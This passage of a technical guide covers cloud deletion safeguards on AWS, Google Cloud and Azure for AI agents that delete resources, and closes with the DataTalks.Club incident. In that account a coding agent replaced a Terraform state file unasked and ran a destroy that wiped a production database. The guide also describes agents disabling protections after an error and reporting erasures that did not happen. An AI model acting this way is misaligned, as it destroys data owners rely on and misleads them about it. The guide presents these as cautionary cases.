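If a new file has taken the deleted file's name, the restored copy replaces it. The new file becomes noncurrent if versioning is on and soft-deleted if not, so it isn't lost, but applications that read from that name will get old data. Adding `ifGenerationMatch=0` to the restore request prevents this by making the request fail if a live file with that name exists.

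### Azure's two soft-delete settings

Azure has one soft-delete setting for blobs and another for containers. Each applies to a whole storage account and has its own window of 1 to 365 days. The command that shows whether versioning is on, `az storage account blob-service-properties show`, reports both:

- `deleteRetentionPolicy` covers blobs deleted one at a time.
- `containerDeleteRetentionPolicy` covers deleted containers.

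Each has an `enabled` value and a number of `days`. An agent has to read the setting that matches its deletion, because neither does the other's job:

| Deleted item (versioning off) | Only blob soft delete on | Only container soft delete on |
|---|---|---|
| One blob | can be restored | lost |
| A container and its blobs | lost | can be restored |
| The storage account | not covered | not covered |

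Even if an account keeps deleted blobs for a year, Microsoft says that they can't be recovered after an agent deletes their container unless container soft delete is also on. Container soft delete restores only whole containers, as they were when they were deleted. According to Microsoft's *Soft delete for containers*, a container can be restored only under its original name, and only if no new container is using that name.

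Azure calculates the restore deadline the same way as Google Cloud. For both Azure settings, a deleted item keeps the window that was in force when it was deleted, even if someone later changes the window or turns the setting off. Microsoft says that deleted blobs remain recoverable until their window ends.

Microsoft turns on blob soft delete by default for accounts created in the web portal, but not for those created with PowerShell or the Azure command line. Scripts and agents generally use the command line, so the accounts they create are most likely to lack it. When soft delete is off, the retention period may be blank, as in the example in Microsoft's *Get-AzStorageBlobServiceProperty*, which shows `DeleteRetentionPolicy.Enabled` as `False` and no number of days.

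### Where Azure's answers and instructions mislead

An agent with access only to the data plane can call Get Blob Service Properties instead, but the response includes blob soft delete and not container soft delete. An agent that relies on this call can't tell whether a deleted container would be recoverable and should treat that as unknown.

The same response contains several `RetentionPolicy` elements, which set how long Azure keeps logs and usage statistics. A separate element, `DeleteRetentionPolicy`, sets how long it keeps deleted blobs. In the sample response in Microsoft's *Get Blob Service Properties*, logs are kept for seven days and deleted blobs for five. A script that reads the days from the first `RetentionPolicy` would report a window two days too long, and would report a window even if blob soft delete were off. Azure includes `DeleteRetentionPolicy` only when the request's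 `x-ms-version` header is 2017-07-29 or later, so if the element is missing, the agent may have requested an older version.

Microsoft's instructions contain a more serious trap for accounts with a hierarchical namespace (storage organised in real directories). To check the current soft-delete settings from the command line, they give this command:

`az storage fs service-properties update --delete-retention false`

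followed by the account's connection details. That is an `update` command, and its option turns soft delete off. An agent that copied it in order to check whether files were protected would remove the protection and might then delete the files. The PowerShell command on the same page, `Get-AzStorageServiceProperty -ServiceType Blob`, only reads the settings. Even when a provider's documentation describes a command as a check, an agent should look at the verb before running it.

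### Losing soft-deleted data early on Azure

Google guarantees that soft-deleted data stays restorable until its window ends, but Azure lets an owner give up that guarantee. In *Permanent Delete of Soft deleted Snapshot and Versions without disabling Soft Delete*, a post on a Microsoft blog, Deeksha_S_A (2024) explains that a caller can permanently delete soft-deleted snapshots (read-only copies of a blob from one moment) and versions before their window ends. The account must allow this through a setting that Microsoft lists as `allowPermanentDelete` inside `deleteRetentionPolicy`. If it is `true`, a snapshot or version may be erased before its restore deadline.

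Reusing a deleted blob's name can also destroy data that Azure was keeping. Azure has several types of blob, including block blobs for ordinary files and page blobs for disks. If an agent uploads a blob of a different type under the deleted blob's name, Azure permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data for that name, unless versioning is on. If the new blob is of the same type, Azure keeps a snapshot of the old one. An agent should therefore restore a deleted blob before uploading anything else under its name.

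Some changes to a blob never produce a soft-deleted copy. Blob soft delete doesn't protect a blob in the archive tier (Azure's cheapest storage, for data that people rarely read) from an overwrite, so the old content is lost. It also doesn't protect data that a program overwrites inside a page blob with the Put Page operation, which Azure's virtual machines use to write to older-style disks. In an account with a hierarchical namespace, a file that reaches its expiry date isn't soft-deleted either. If an agent clears out old files by setting expiry dates, soft delete can't restore them as it could after a delete request.

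Versioning changes how a restore works on Azure. When versioning and soft delete are both on, a plain delete leaves behind a previous version, which stays until someone or a lifecycle rule deletes it and becomes soft-deleted only then. The usual restore operation, Undelete Blob, restores soft-deleted versions and snapshots but not the current version, so the file may still be missing from ordinary reads afterward. To get the file back, the agent has to copy a previous version into place.

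### Deleting the storage account

Neither soft-delete setting survives the deletion of the storage account. The account itself may be recoverable, but Microsoft describes this as a best-effort attempt and doesn't guarantee it. Microsoft's *Recover a deleted storage account* sets several conditions:

- The deletion happened within the past 14 days.
- The owner had created the account under Azure Resource Manager, the current management system.
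- Nobody has since created an account with the same name.
- The person recovering it has the `Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/write` permission.

If the Azure storage account's resource group was also deleted, someone has to recreate the group before restoring the account. If the account used the customer's own encryption keys and the key vault holding them was also deleted, someone has to restore the vault before the account. Azure doesn't recreate the account's private network connections, so applications that used them may still fail after the account is restored.

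An account with both soft-delete windows set to 365 days can therefore be restored for at most 14 days after the account itself is deleted, and recovery is not guaranteed. The blob service properties don't show this. Before deleting a storage account, an agent should treat the data as unrecoverable unless a separate copy exists, and should tell the owner so before asking for approval.

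## Object locks, retention policies and holds that refuse a deletion

An object lock, a retention policy or a hold makes the provider refuse the deletion itself, which versioning and soft delete do not. Companies use them mostly for records that a regulator wants unaltered for years, and increasingly against ransomware. They are the strongest protection a stored file can have, but are easy to misjudge because the setting on a bucket often differs from the setting on a file inside it.

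### What S3 locks, and for how long

A flag on the bucket makes S3 Object Lock possible, but AWS's *Applying Amazon S3 Object Lock at scale for petabytes of existing data* explains that the flag alone locks nothing. Locks are stored in the metadata of individual object versions. A retention period gives a version a retain-until date, before which S3 refuses to erase it. A legal hold has no date and lasts until someone removes it. A version can have both, one or neither, and two versions of the same object can have different locks.

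An owner can also give the bucket a default retention period. S3 then sets the retain-until date of each newly uploaded version to its creation time plus that period. The default does not apply to files already in the bucket.

Enabling Object Lock from the command line also turns on versioning. After that, nobody can disable Object Lock or suspend versioning on the bucket, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*. A plain DELETE therefore can't erase a file there the way it can in a bucket with versioning suspended.

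### Three read calls

The first call reads the bucket's configuration:

`aws s3api get-object-lock-configuration --bucket my-bucket`

In the sample response in AWS's *get-object-lock-configuration*, `ObjectLockEnabled` is `Enabled` and the default rule has the mode `COMPLIANCE` and a period of 50 days. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can erase the bucket's files for 50 days. All it means is that a file uploaded now, without lock settings of its own, would get a 50-day lock. The response can also contain `Enabled` and no rule, in which case new files get no lock unless the uploader asks for one. (If the bucket doesn't have Object Lock, S3 returns an error.)

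The other two calls read one version of one file:

`aws s3api get-object-retention --bucket my-bucket --key ledger.csv --version-id ID`

`aws s3api get-object-legal-hold --bucket my-bucket --key ledger.csv --version-id ID`

The retention call returns the mode and a `RetainUntilDate` (AWS, *GetObjectRetention*), and the legal hold call returns `ON` or `OFF` (AWS, *GetObjectLegalHold*). Without a version ID, both calls describe the current version, so an agent about to erase an older version has to include that version's ID in the check. A single HeadObject request returns the mode, the date and the legal hold status.

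Here is how four files might look on 7 October 2026 in a bucket whose owner set the 50-day default on 1 September:

| File | History | Retain-until date | Legal hold | Does S3 refuse to erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2025.csv` | uploaded before the default existed | none | `OFF` | no |
| `ledger.csv` | uploaded on 10 September | 30 October | `OFF` | yes |
| `temp.csv` | uploaded on 1 October with its own one-day lock | 2 October | `OFF` | no |
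| `contract.pdf` | uploaded in 2024, legal hold added later | none | `ON` | yes |

The bucket's configuration is the same in all four rows. The default did not apply to `temp.csv` because an upload's own lock settings override it, as AWS's *Configuring S3 Object Lock* notes. For the same reason, AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* warns that a bucket default is not an enforcement control. Conversely, if the owner removed the default tomorrow, the bucket would look unprotected, but `ledger.csv` would stay locked until 30 October.

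For a bucket with millions of files, an agent can use S3 Inventory, a scheduled report that can include each version's lock details. A report may be up to 48 hours old, so the agent can use it for planning but should still query a version directly before deleting it.

### A delete that succeeds on a locked file

A user asks an agent to remove `ledger.csv`. The agent skips the read calls and sends a plain DELETE, assuming S3 will reject the request if the file is locked. S3 returns a success code, and ordinary reads of the file now return a 404 error. The agent reports that the file had no lock and is gone.

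Both claims are wrong. The request only added a delete marker, and S3 will refuse to erase the locked version until 30 October. If the user was acting on a customer's request to erase personal data, the agent has reported an erasure that did not happen.

| Request for `ledger.csv` | If the version has a lock | If it has no lock |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE without a version ID | success, adds a delete marker | success, adds a delete marker |
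| DELETE with the version's ID | 403 error, erases nothing | success, erases the version |
| Upload under the same name | success, old version stays locked | success, old version becomes noncurrent |

The read calls are the only safe way for an agent to check whether a file is locked. Only the delete request in the middle row gives different results for locked and unlocked files, and trying it as a test would permanently delete any file without a lock. A 403 error also wouldn't prove that the file is locked, because S3 returns the same error when the caller lacks permission to delete.

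Lifecycle rules still add delete markers to locked files, so a locked file can disappear from ordinary listings without anyone sending a delete request. The markers are not locked, so someone with the right permission can remove them.

A lock also doesn't protect the key that encrypts the object. AWS warns that a locked object may become unreadable if someone deletes that key. An agent asked to clear out unused encryption keys could make years of locked records unreadable without deleting any of them.

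### Governance mode and compliance mode

Every S3 retention period is in either compliance or governance mode. In compliance mode, no identity in the account can delete the object version, shorten its retention period or remove the lock before the retain-until date. In governance mode, only identities with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can do so.

`COMPLIANCE` with a future date means nobody can delete the file before then, at least while the account exists. `GOVERNANCE` with the same date still lets anyone with permission to bypass the lock delete the file, and the lock doesn't show who has that permission. An agent often can't find out, because listing what every identity in an account may do takes much broader access than reading one file's lock. It should then tell its user that the file is locked until 30 October except against anyone who has permission to bypass the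 lock. If the agent has that permission, the lock offers little protection from the agent's mistakes, and the owner would do well to remove the permission.

A legal hold works independently of both modes. The governance exemption doesn't lift it, but anyone with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission can remove it. Once the hold is removed, the version is protected only if it also has a retention period that is still running.

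A lock is much easier to lengthen than to shorten. Anyone with `s3:PutObjectRetention` can move a retain-until date later, and in compliance mode nobody can move it back. An agent that types 2036 instead of 2026 commits the owner to ten more years of storage charges. AWS also says that an owner can't fulfil a data deletion request, such as one under European privacy law, for an object with a compliance lock. The maximum period is 100 years, though an owner can set a lower limit in the bucket's policy. An agent should ask before adding a compliance lock as a precaution, as it would before an irreversible deletion.

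### Dates that move

Since September 2026, an owner can also lock a version for a period that starts with a future event, such as the end of a contract (AWS, *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). The owner places an event hold with a duration, and the version stays locked while the hold is on. When someone releases the hold, S3 keeps the version locked for the full duration from that moment, whereas a legal hold's protection ends as soon as someone removes it.

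While an event hold is on, S3 reports the retain-until date as the current time plus the retention duration. If the duration is one year, an agent that checks on 1 January 2027 gets 1 January 2028, and one that checks a month later gets 1 February 2028. S3 would refuse a deletion scheduled for the first date. Two different readings suggest that a hold is on or that someone has extended the date. Identical readings don't rule out a hold, because after someone shortens the duration, the reported date stays the same until the current time plus the new duration is later than that date. S3 Inventory can list the hold's status.

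For event holds, AWS describes an arrangement in which one identity can release holds and another can delete versions, but neither can do both. In compliance mode with a 30-day duration, the owner has 30 days to notice a mistaken release before anyone can erase the data. An agent that deletes old versions shouldn't also be able to release their holds.

### Google's retention policies and holds

Google Cloud's main equivalent is a bucket retention policy, which sets a minimum age for deletion. Unlike the S3 default, it covers files already in the bucket. In an example in Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*, an owner applies a one-year policy to a bucket with one file a month old and another two years old. Nobody can delete the newer file for another 11 months, but anyone with permission can delete the older one immediately. If someone replaces the older file, the replacement's age starts at zero,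 so the policy protects it for a year.

`gcloud storage buckets describe` prints the bucket's retention policy, and each object's metadata includes a retention expiration time, the earliest time anyone can delete the object. An earlier delete or overwrite fails with the error `403 - retentionPolicyNotMet`, unless the bucket has versioning on, in which case a request can still make the live version noncurrent. As on S3, a successful plain delete in a versioned bucket therefore doesn't show that the file was unprotected.

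A lock on S3 protects an object, whereas locking a retention policy on Google Cloud protects the policy from being weakened. An unlocked policy already blocks deletions, but anyone with permission to update the bucket can shorten or remove it. Once someone locks the policy, nobody can remove it, and the retention period can only be extended. Nobody can delete the bucket until every object in it has reached the required age. Google also automatically places a lien on the project, but project owners have permission to remove it. Google goes further than S3 by refusing to destroy a key version in its key management service if that version encrypts unexpired objects in a locked bucket.

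Google can also apply retention to a single file. The retention configuration has a retain-until time and a mode, which according to Google Cloud's *Object Retention Lock* is either `Unlocked` or `Locked`. Even in `Unlocked` mode, the file can't be deleted until that time has passed, unless an authorised user changes or removes the configuration first. A program could easily misread `Unlocked` as meaning that the file is free to delete. If a file also falls under a bucket policy, the later of the two dates applies.

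Holds are flags on individual objects, and Google Cloud has two types, temporary and event-based. Nobody can delete or replace an object while either is on. Google Cloud's *Object holds* notes that the two types behave identically when no retention period applies to the object. If the bucket has a retention policy, releasing an event-based hold restarts the object's retention period. For example, if someone today releases the event-based hold on a three-year-old file in a bucket with a one-year policy, the file stays protected for another year, even though its age suggests that the retention period has ended.

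### Azure's immutability policies

Azure's time-based retention policy stops anyone from changing or deleting a blob until a set number of days after its creation. A legal hold does the same until someone clears it. An owner can set either one on a container, where it also covers existing blobs, or on individual blob versions if the account supports this.

`az storage container immutability-policy show` returns a container's retention period in days and a `state` of `Unlocked` or `Locked`, and `az storage container legal-hold show` returns its legal holds. Neither command lists policies on individual blob versions, so the agent also has to read each version's properties. `Unlocked` is misleading, as it is on Google Cloud, because the policy already blocks deletions. Anyone allowed to manage the policy can shorten or remove it until it is locked, after which its period can only be extended.

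| Setting | Who can shorten or remove it early |
|---|---|
| S3 retention, governance mode | holders of the exempting permission |
| S3 retention, compliance mode | nobody |
| S3 legal hold | holders of `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` |
| Google bucket policy, unlocked | anyone who may update the bucket |
| Google object retention, `Unlocked` | authorised users |
| Google bucket policy or object retention, locked | nobody |
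| Google hold | anyone who may edit the object's metadata |
| Azure time-based policy, unlocked | anyone who may manage the policy |
| Azure time-based policy, locked | nobody |
| Azure legal hold | anyone with permission to clear it |

### When a lock expires

S3 keeps an object version after its retain-until date passes, but a delete request or lifecycle rule can then erase it unless a legal hold is on.

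Suppose the agent adds its delete marker to `ledger.csv` at 14:00 UTC on 7 October, and a lifecycle rule erases noncurrent versions after seven days. Without a lock, the restore deadline would be 00:00 UTC on 15 October. S3 won't apply the rule to a locked version, so the content survives until the lock ends on 30 October. After that, the rule can erase it at any time because the seven days have already passed.

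With a 60-day rule, the lifecycle deadline would fall at the start of 7 December, well after the lock ends on 30 October. Between those dates the rule won't delete the version, but a person or agent with permission to delete versions can, so the owner can't count on the file after the lock ends.

An agent that gets a 403 error on 29 October because a file is locked might leave the request in a queue that retries failed jobs every night. If the lock has ended two nights later, the retry deletes the file without anyone having reconsidered the decision. After a refusal, the agent should cancel the retries and tell the owner when the lock ends. A later deletion needs fresh approval, because the end of a lock doesn't show that nobody needs the file any more.

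The time a lock ends also matters, but a code sample from AWS prints only the retain-until date. If a lock ends at 00:00 UTC on 1 January, someone reading that output could assume that the file is protected throughout that day.

On Google Cloud, soft delete may still give a file another window if someone deletes it after its lock ends.

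## Deletion protection and surviving backups for servers and databases

No one in the account can override a compliance-mode lock on an S3 file, but servers and databases rarely have protection that strong. They usually rely on deletion protection, and on most services anyone who can edit the resource can turn it off. If the resource is then deleted, only backups can restore the data, and some backups are deleted with the database they came from.

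### Termination protection on Amazon EC2

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, which AWS calls instances. AWS calls deleting one "terminating" it, and the safeguard against this is termination protection. An agent can read it with this command, which AWS gives for troubleshooting:

`aws ec2 describe-instance-attribute --instance-id i-1234567890 --attribute disableApiTermination`

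If the attribute is `true`, termination protection is on and EC2 will reject a request to terminate the server. If it is `false`, protection is off, which is the default according to AWS's *Change instance termination protection*. The `false` value is easy to misread because the attribute's name contains a negative.

A terminate request may still fail when `disableApiTermination` is `false`, because EC2's stop protection blocks termination as well as stopping. AWS notes that stop protection doesn't set `disableApiTermination`. To predict the result, an agent should also read `disableApiStop`.

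Trusting a termination protection value of `true` is the more serious mistake. The setting covers API requests to terminate the server, but the server can still be lost in other ways.

One is a shutdown from inside the server. Shutting down the operating system normally just stops an EC2 server, which can be started again later. But if the server's `InstanceInitiatedShutdownBehavior` attribute is `terminate`, running `shutdown` in its terminal deletes the server, even with termination protection on. An agent logged in to the server could do this without any cloud permissions. AWS's *Change the instance initiated shutdown behavior* explains that the attribute has no effect on a stop request sent through the API or the web console, so stopping the server that way is safe. The command above also reads this attribute, with `instanceInitiatedShutdownBehavior` as the last word.

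Auto Scaling, the AWS service that adds and removes servers to match demand, also ignores termination protection. It can terminate a protected server that is marked unhealthy or no longer needed. An agent that lowers a group's size from four servers to two is therefore requesting two deletions, even though its command doesn't include the word "delete". A separate setting called scale-in protection stops Auto Scaling from removing a server when the group shrinks, but it doesn't block a terminate request from a person or an agent. An owner who wants both kinds of protection has to turn on both settings, and even then, AWS's *Use instance scale-in protection to control instance termination* lists `terminate-instance-in-auto-scaling-group` as a command that bypasses them.

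AWS may also terminate a protected server as part of a scheduled event. Spot Instances, which are cheap servers that AWS can take back at short notice, can't have termination protection.

EC2 can terminate some of the servers named in a request and still report a failure, so an agent can't assume from the error that they all survived. AWS gives an example with four servers in two Availability Zones (separate groups of data centres). Servers 1 and 2 are in zone A, servers 3 and 4 are in zone B, and only server 3 is protected. If one request names all four, EC2 terminates servers 1 and 2 but reports a failure. Server 4 survives only because it shares a zone with server 3. Sending a separate request for each server avoids this problem.

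### Servers and databases on Google Cloud

On Compute Engine, Google's equivalent of EC2, the `deletionProtection` field is `false` by default. Google Cloud doesn't allow deletion protection on servers in a managed instance group, which it creates from a shared template and can add or remove automatically, so `false` on one of these servers isn't evidence that the owner forgot to turn protection on or considers the server disposable.

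Deletion protection doesn't prevent anyone from stopping, resetting or suspending a Compute Engine server, or from shutting it down from inside. These actions interrupt the server's work but leave the server and its persistent disks in place. Google gives a stopped server the status `TERMINATED`, while on AWS `terminated` means that the server has been permanently deleted. An agent used to AWS might therefore mistake a stopped Google server for a leftover and delete it, when its owner had only switched it off temporarily.

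For Cloud SQL, `gcloud sql instances describe INSTANCE_NAME` returns the setting as `settings.deletionProtectionEnabled`. Google's instructions call the field `deletionProtection`, as on Compute Engine, but the sample requests beneath them use `deletionProtectionEnabled`. A script that looks for `deletionProtection` may find nothing and report a protected database as unprotected.

Google Cloud leaves deletion protection off by default unless someone creates the instance in the web console or with Terraform. A clone copies the original's setting, but a read replica (a continuously updated copy that serves queries) doesn't, so an agent has to check a replica's setting separately from the primary database's.

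An authorised user can still stop, restart or edit a Cloud SQL instance that has deletion protection. A database user can still delete its data with a query, as is also true with an Azure lock or the equivalent protection on AWS.

### What an Azure lock blocks by accident

Azure uses management locks for servers and databases as well as for storage. The command `az lock list` returns all the locks in a subscription, and adding `--resource-group` with a name limits the list to one group. Each lock has a level, `CanNotDelete` or `ReadOnly`, and may include the owner's notes explaining it. An agent that finds notes should pass them on to its user, since they may show whether the resource still matters.

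A lock on a subscription or resource group covers everything inside it, including resources added later. If several locks apply, the most restrictive one takes effect. A query for one server's locks may return nothing even though a lock on its resource group or subscription protects it, so it is safer to list all the locks in the subscription and compare their scopes with the target.

On AWS, automatic scaling can delete a protected server, whereas a delete lock on Azure can block automatic deletions that the owner wants. If a locked resource group contains an Azure Machine Learning workspace, the workspace's clusters can't remove unused nodes, and the owner keeps paying for them. According to Microsoft, a lock can also make backups fail, which is worse. Azure Backup keeps at most 18 restore points in a resource group that it creates for them, and it has to delete old ones to make room. A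 delete lock on that group prevents this, so new backups fail even if an agent added the lock to protect them.

A read-only lock can cause an outage in a similar way. If the lock covers a virtual machine's resource group, nobody can start or restart the machine. Someone who adds a lock as a precaution and then shuts down the machine for maintenance will have to remove the lock to start the machine again.

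Microsoft cautions that a lock on a storage account doesn't protect the containers and blobs in it. A delete lock on a Log Analytics workspace also doesn't prevent users from purging its logs. A few Azure services, including the data platform Azure Databricks, keep their infrastructure in a resource group with a lock owned by a system application. Users can't remove that lock, but deleting the service also deletes the locked group.

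### Protection is no undo

Anyone with the right permission can switch off deletion protection in one call:

| Resource | Command that switches protection off | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 server | `aws ec2 modify-instance-attribute --no-disable-api-termination` | `ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute` |
| RDS database | `aws rds modify-db-instance --no-deletion-protection` | `rds:ModifyDBInstance` |
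| Compute Engine server | `gcloud compute instances update --no-deletion-protection` | `compute.instances.create` |
| Cloud SQL database | `gcloud sql instances patch --no-deletion-protection` | `cloudsql.instances.update` |
| Azure resource | `az lock delete` | `Microsoft.Authorization/locks/*` |

(Each command also needs the name or ID of its target.)

On AWS and Google Cloud, these permissions cover ordinary work such as resizing a database, so an agent that maintains one will usually have them. Azure is stricter. The Owner and User Access Administrator roles and some specialised roles can remove locks, but an agent that can only edit resources can't. Against such an agent, a lock gives much better protection than a setting the agent can turn off.

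According to AWS, when termination protection blocks a request, EC2's error message reads "Modify its 'disableApiTermination' instance attribute". As with S3's `BucketNotEmpty` error, an agent may treat the message as its next step, and then disable the protection and terminate the server in two calls. After any refusal of this kind, the agent should stop and ask, because the user may not know that the target is protected, and someone else may have turned the protection on.

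Turning off deletion protection on an RDS database causes no outage, so users notice nothing. The next delete request, perhaps from a different script the following week, will succeed. An agent that turns protection off for an approved deletion should turn it back on if the deletion doesn't go ahead.

### Which RDS databases have protection

RDS is the AWS service that runs databases for customers. `aws rds describe-db-instances` lists them, and each entry has a `DeletionProtection` field. Each call covers only one AWS region (a geographic area with its own data centres), so the agent has to name the right one.

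The default for deletion protection depends on how the database is created. When AWS introduced the feature, it turned protection on for databases created in the web console with the "production" option (AWS, 2018). AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* now lists the default as on for instances created in the console, while *deletionProtection*, an AWS programming reference entry, lists it as off. Terraform's RDS resource also leaves protection off unless the configuration sets `deletion_protection = true`. Databases that scripts and agents create are therefore the most likely to lack protection, as with soft delete on Azure storage accounts.

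An agent that knows Terraform created a database still can't infer much about its deletion protection without knowing the provider, because Google documents a default for Cloud SQL that is the opposite of AWS's usual one. AWS's own defaults also vary, with *deletionProtection* on by default for its Neptune graph database, so reading the field is easier than remembering each default.

Aurora, AWS's own database engine, needs a different read call, `aws rds describe-db-clusters`. Aurora instances belong to a cluster that holds the data, and deletion protection is set on the cluster. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled*, which describes an automated compliance check, warns that the check may therefore return "not applicable" for an Aurora instance.

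### What one DeleteDBInstance request removes

If deletion protection is off, whether an RDS database's data survives depends mainly on two choices in the DeleteDBInstance API request.

According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, RDS by default makes a final snapshot, a last copy of the database, before deleting it, but the request must supply a name for the snapshot in `FinalDBSnapshotIdentifier`. A request with neither a name nor `SkipFinalSnapshot` set to true returns an error. An agent can clear the error by choosing a name or by adding `--skip-final-snapshot`, but the second option leaves no final copy.

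The same temptation arises when the chosen name already belongs to another snapshot or the account has reached its snapshot limit. A new name solves the first problem. If the account is at its limit, the owner should decide which old snapshot can be deleted.

RDS can't make a final snapshot of a database whose status is `failed`, `incompatible-restore` or `incompatible-network`, so the database can be deleted only with `SkipFinalSnapshot` turned on. An agent doing repairs is quite likely to meet this case, since broken databases are the ones people most want to replace. The agent can check the status beforehand in the `DBInstanceStatus` field of `describe-db-instances`. If it is one of these three, only earlier backups will remain after the deletion.

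The other choice is `DeleteAutomatedBackups`, which defaults to true. Unless the request sets it to false, RDS removes the automated backups immediately after deleting the database. Someone relying on the company's "30 days of backups" may find that the command that deleted the database also removed them.

AWS's own pages disagree about this. The opening of the *DeleteDBInstance* reference states that all automated backups go and can't be recovered. AWS's *How do I delete Amazon RDS resources?* states that RDS keeps them for the configured retention period. Each is right for one value of the parameter, and the reference gives removal as the default. An agent shouldn't rely on either statement when it can set the value itself:

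```
aws rds delete-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier mydb \
  --final-db-snapshot-identifier mydb-final-20261007 \
  --no-delete-automated-backups
```

This command asks for both a final snapshot and retained backups. AWS's own two examples each ask for only one of them.

The response to a delete request can also mislead an agent. In AWS's sample, the request skips the final snapshot and leaves the automated backup setting at its default, which removes those backups. RDS still returns a description of the database with a `BackupRetentionPeriod` of 7 and a `LatestRestorableTime` a few minutes earlier. Those two fields only describe the database as it was before the deletion, but an agent could easily conclude from them that the owner has seven days to restore it.

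Nobody can cancel the deletion once it begins, so it is better to take a manual snapshot first and send the delete request only after the snapshot's status is `available`. AWS also recommends taking a manual snapshot beforehand, but its reason is that this shortens the deletion.

### What survives, and until when

| Copy of the database | After the deletion | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Manual snapshot | stays | when someone deletes it |
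| Final snapshot | exists if the request asked for it | when someone deletes it |
| Automated backups in the same region | removed unless the request retains them | when their retention period ends |
| Automated backups replicated to another region | stay, whatever the request says | when their retention period ends |
| Read replica in the same region | becomes a database of its own | when someone deletes it |

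Before deleting a database, an agent can list its manual snapshots with `aws rds describe-db-snapshots --snapshot-type manual` and its automated backups with `aws rds describe-db-instance-automated-backups`. It should check the date of the newest manual snapshot, since an old one won't contain recent data. To find automated backups in another region, it has to repeat the second command there. It should also record the database's `DbiResourceId`, an internal identifier that can be used to find its retained backups after the database is deleted.

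A replica is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the table. It copies changes from the original with little delay, so if a bad query empties a database table an hour before the deletion, that table will normally be empty in the replica too.

Retained automated backups expire one at a time, as they would have if the database were still running, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. No new ones replace them, so fewer restore points remain each day. For example, suppose an agent deletes a database at 15:00 UTC on Wednesday 7 October 2026. The database had nightly backups at 02:00 UTC and a seven-day retention period, so its last backup dates from that morning and expires on about 14 October. By 12 October, the owner can no longer restore the database to its state on 4 October. If a faulty import damaged the data on 5 October, the last clean copy is gone by then, although two days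 of retained backups remain.

RDS keeps a deleted database's retained automated backups for the retention period in force at the time of deletion. If an administrator cuts the period from 30 days to seven on Tuesday and an agent deletes the database on Wednesday, the retained backups last seven days, including any that RDS made while the setting was 30. Google's soft delete, by contrast, keeps the longer window for files deleted before the change. On a running RDS database, shortening the period also removes backups older than the new limit, and setting it to zero turns automated backups off and removes the existing ones. An agent asked to cut storage costs could remove backups this way with one `modify-db-instance` call, without sending a delete request.

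Nobody can change a retained backup after the deletion, so an owner who needs it for longer has to restore the database in time. AWS strongly suggests taking a final snapshot as well, because that doesn't expire. Retained backups have other limits:

- An account can have at most 40 of them in one region, and at the limit a delete request that asks to retain more returns an error.
- They leave out the database's parameter and option groups, which hold its configuration, so the owner may have to set these up again.
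- AWS doesn't offer them for Multi-AZ DB clusters, which spread one database across several data centres.

### Disks, recycle bins and other databases

Deleting a server may delete its disks as well. On EC2, `aws ec2 describe-instances` lists each attached disk with a `DeleteOnTermination` flag, usually `true` for the disk that holds the operating system. Google Cloud's equivalent is `autoDelete`, shown by `gcloud compute instances describe`. Google Cloud's sample code for creating a protected server sets `autoDelete` to true for the main disk, so once someone turns off the server's protection, deleting the server also deletes that disk. On Azure, each disk has a `deleteOption` of either `Delete` or `Detach`.

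An agent should read the flag on every disk, because deleting a server may delete one disk and keep another. Many small companies run their database on an ordinary server, where this flag determines whether the data survives. In RDS Custom, a version of RDS that gives customers access to the underlying server, deleting the database also permanently deletes the server and its disks.

AWS also has a Recycle Bin, which can keep deleted disks and disk snapshots for a time, but only if a retention rule covered them before the deletion. `aws rbin list-rules --resource-type EBS_SNAPSHOT` lists the rules for snapshots. If the list is empty, a deleted snapshot can't be recovered. The Recycle Bin doesn't cover RDS snapshots, so it can't restore a database backup that an agent deletes.

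Cloud SQL keeps an instance's backups after deletion if the owner has set `retainBackupsOnDelete` to true. The output of `gcloud sql instances describe` includes this setting. Automated backups still expire on schedule. A separate setting makes Cloud SQL take a final backup. If neither setting is on, it is prudent to copy the data elsewhere before deleting the instance.

Azure SQL databases belong to a logical server, which groups several databases under one address. When someone deletes a single database, Azure keeps its automated backups for the retention period, and `az sql db list-deleted` lists the databases that can still be restored. If an agent deletes the logical server instead, it shouldn't expect those backups to survive. In that case, it is safer to look for long-term backups, which the owner has to set up separately.

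### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The deletion at DataTalks.Club on 26 February 2026 involved most of these settings. Alexey Grigorev, the owner, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. He decided to add the new site to his existing Terraform setup for the DataTalks.Club course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

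Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the file was still on the old one. When the agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` at about 10 p.m., Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

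He asked the agent to find the duplicates with the AWS command line and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the old state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real course platform.

The agent then had trouble deleting some items one by one. It proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file, arguing that Terraform had created the resources and would remove them more cleanly. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, and he let the agent run the command. The argument might have been right with the state file used earlier, but with the old one the command deleted the production database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. The database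 held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Grigorev looked for the automated snapshot that RDS made every night at 2 a.m., but the list of snapshots was empty. The event log showed that RDS had made the backup, though he couldn't open the backup itself. AWS support later told him that the request was to delete the database and all its snapshots. This is consistent with a request that skipped the final snapshot and left `DeleteAutomatedBackups` at its default.

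Around midnight he upgraded to a paid support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS costs, and support replied in roughly 40 minutes. The support staff could see a snapshot that he couldn't. After a long phone call they passed the case to an internal team, and AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. The recovered course-answers table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

A few read calls before the `destroy` would have exposed the risk:

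- `terraform state list` prints every resource in the state file, and `terraform plan -destroy` previews what `terraform destroy` would delete. Both would have included the production database.
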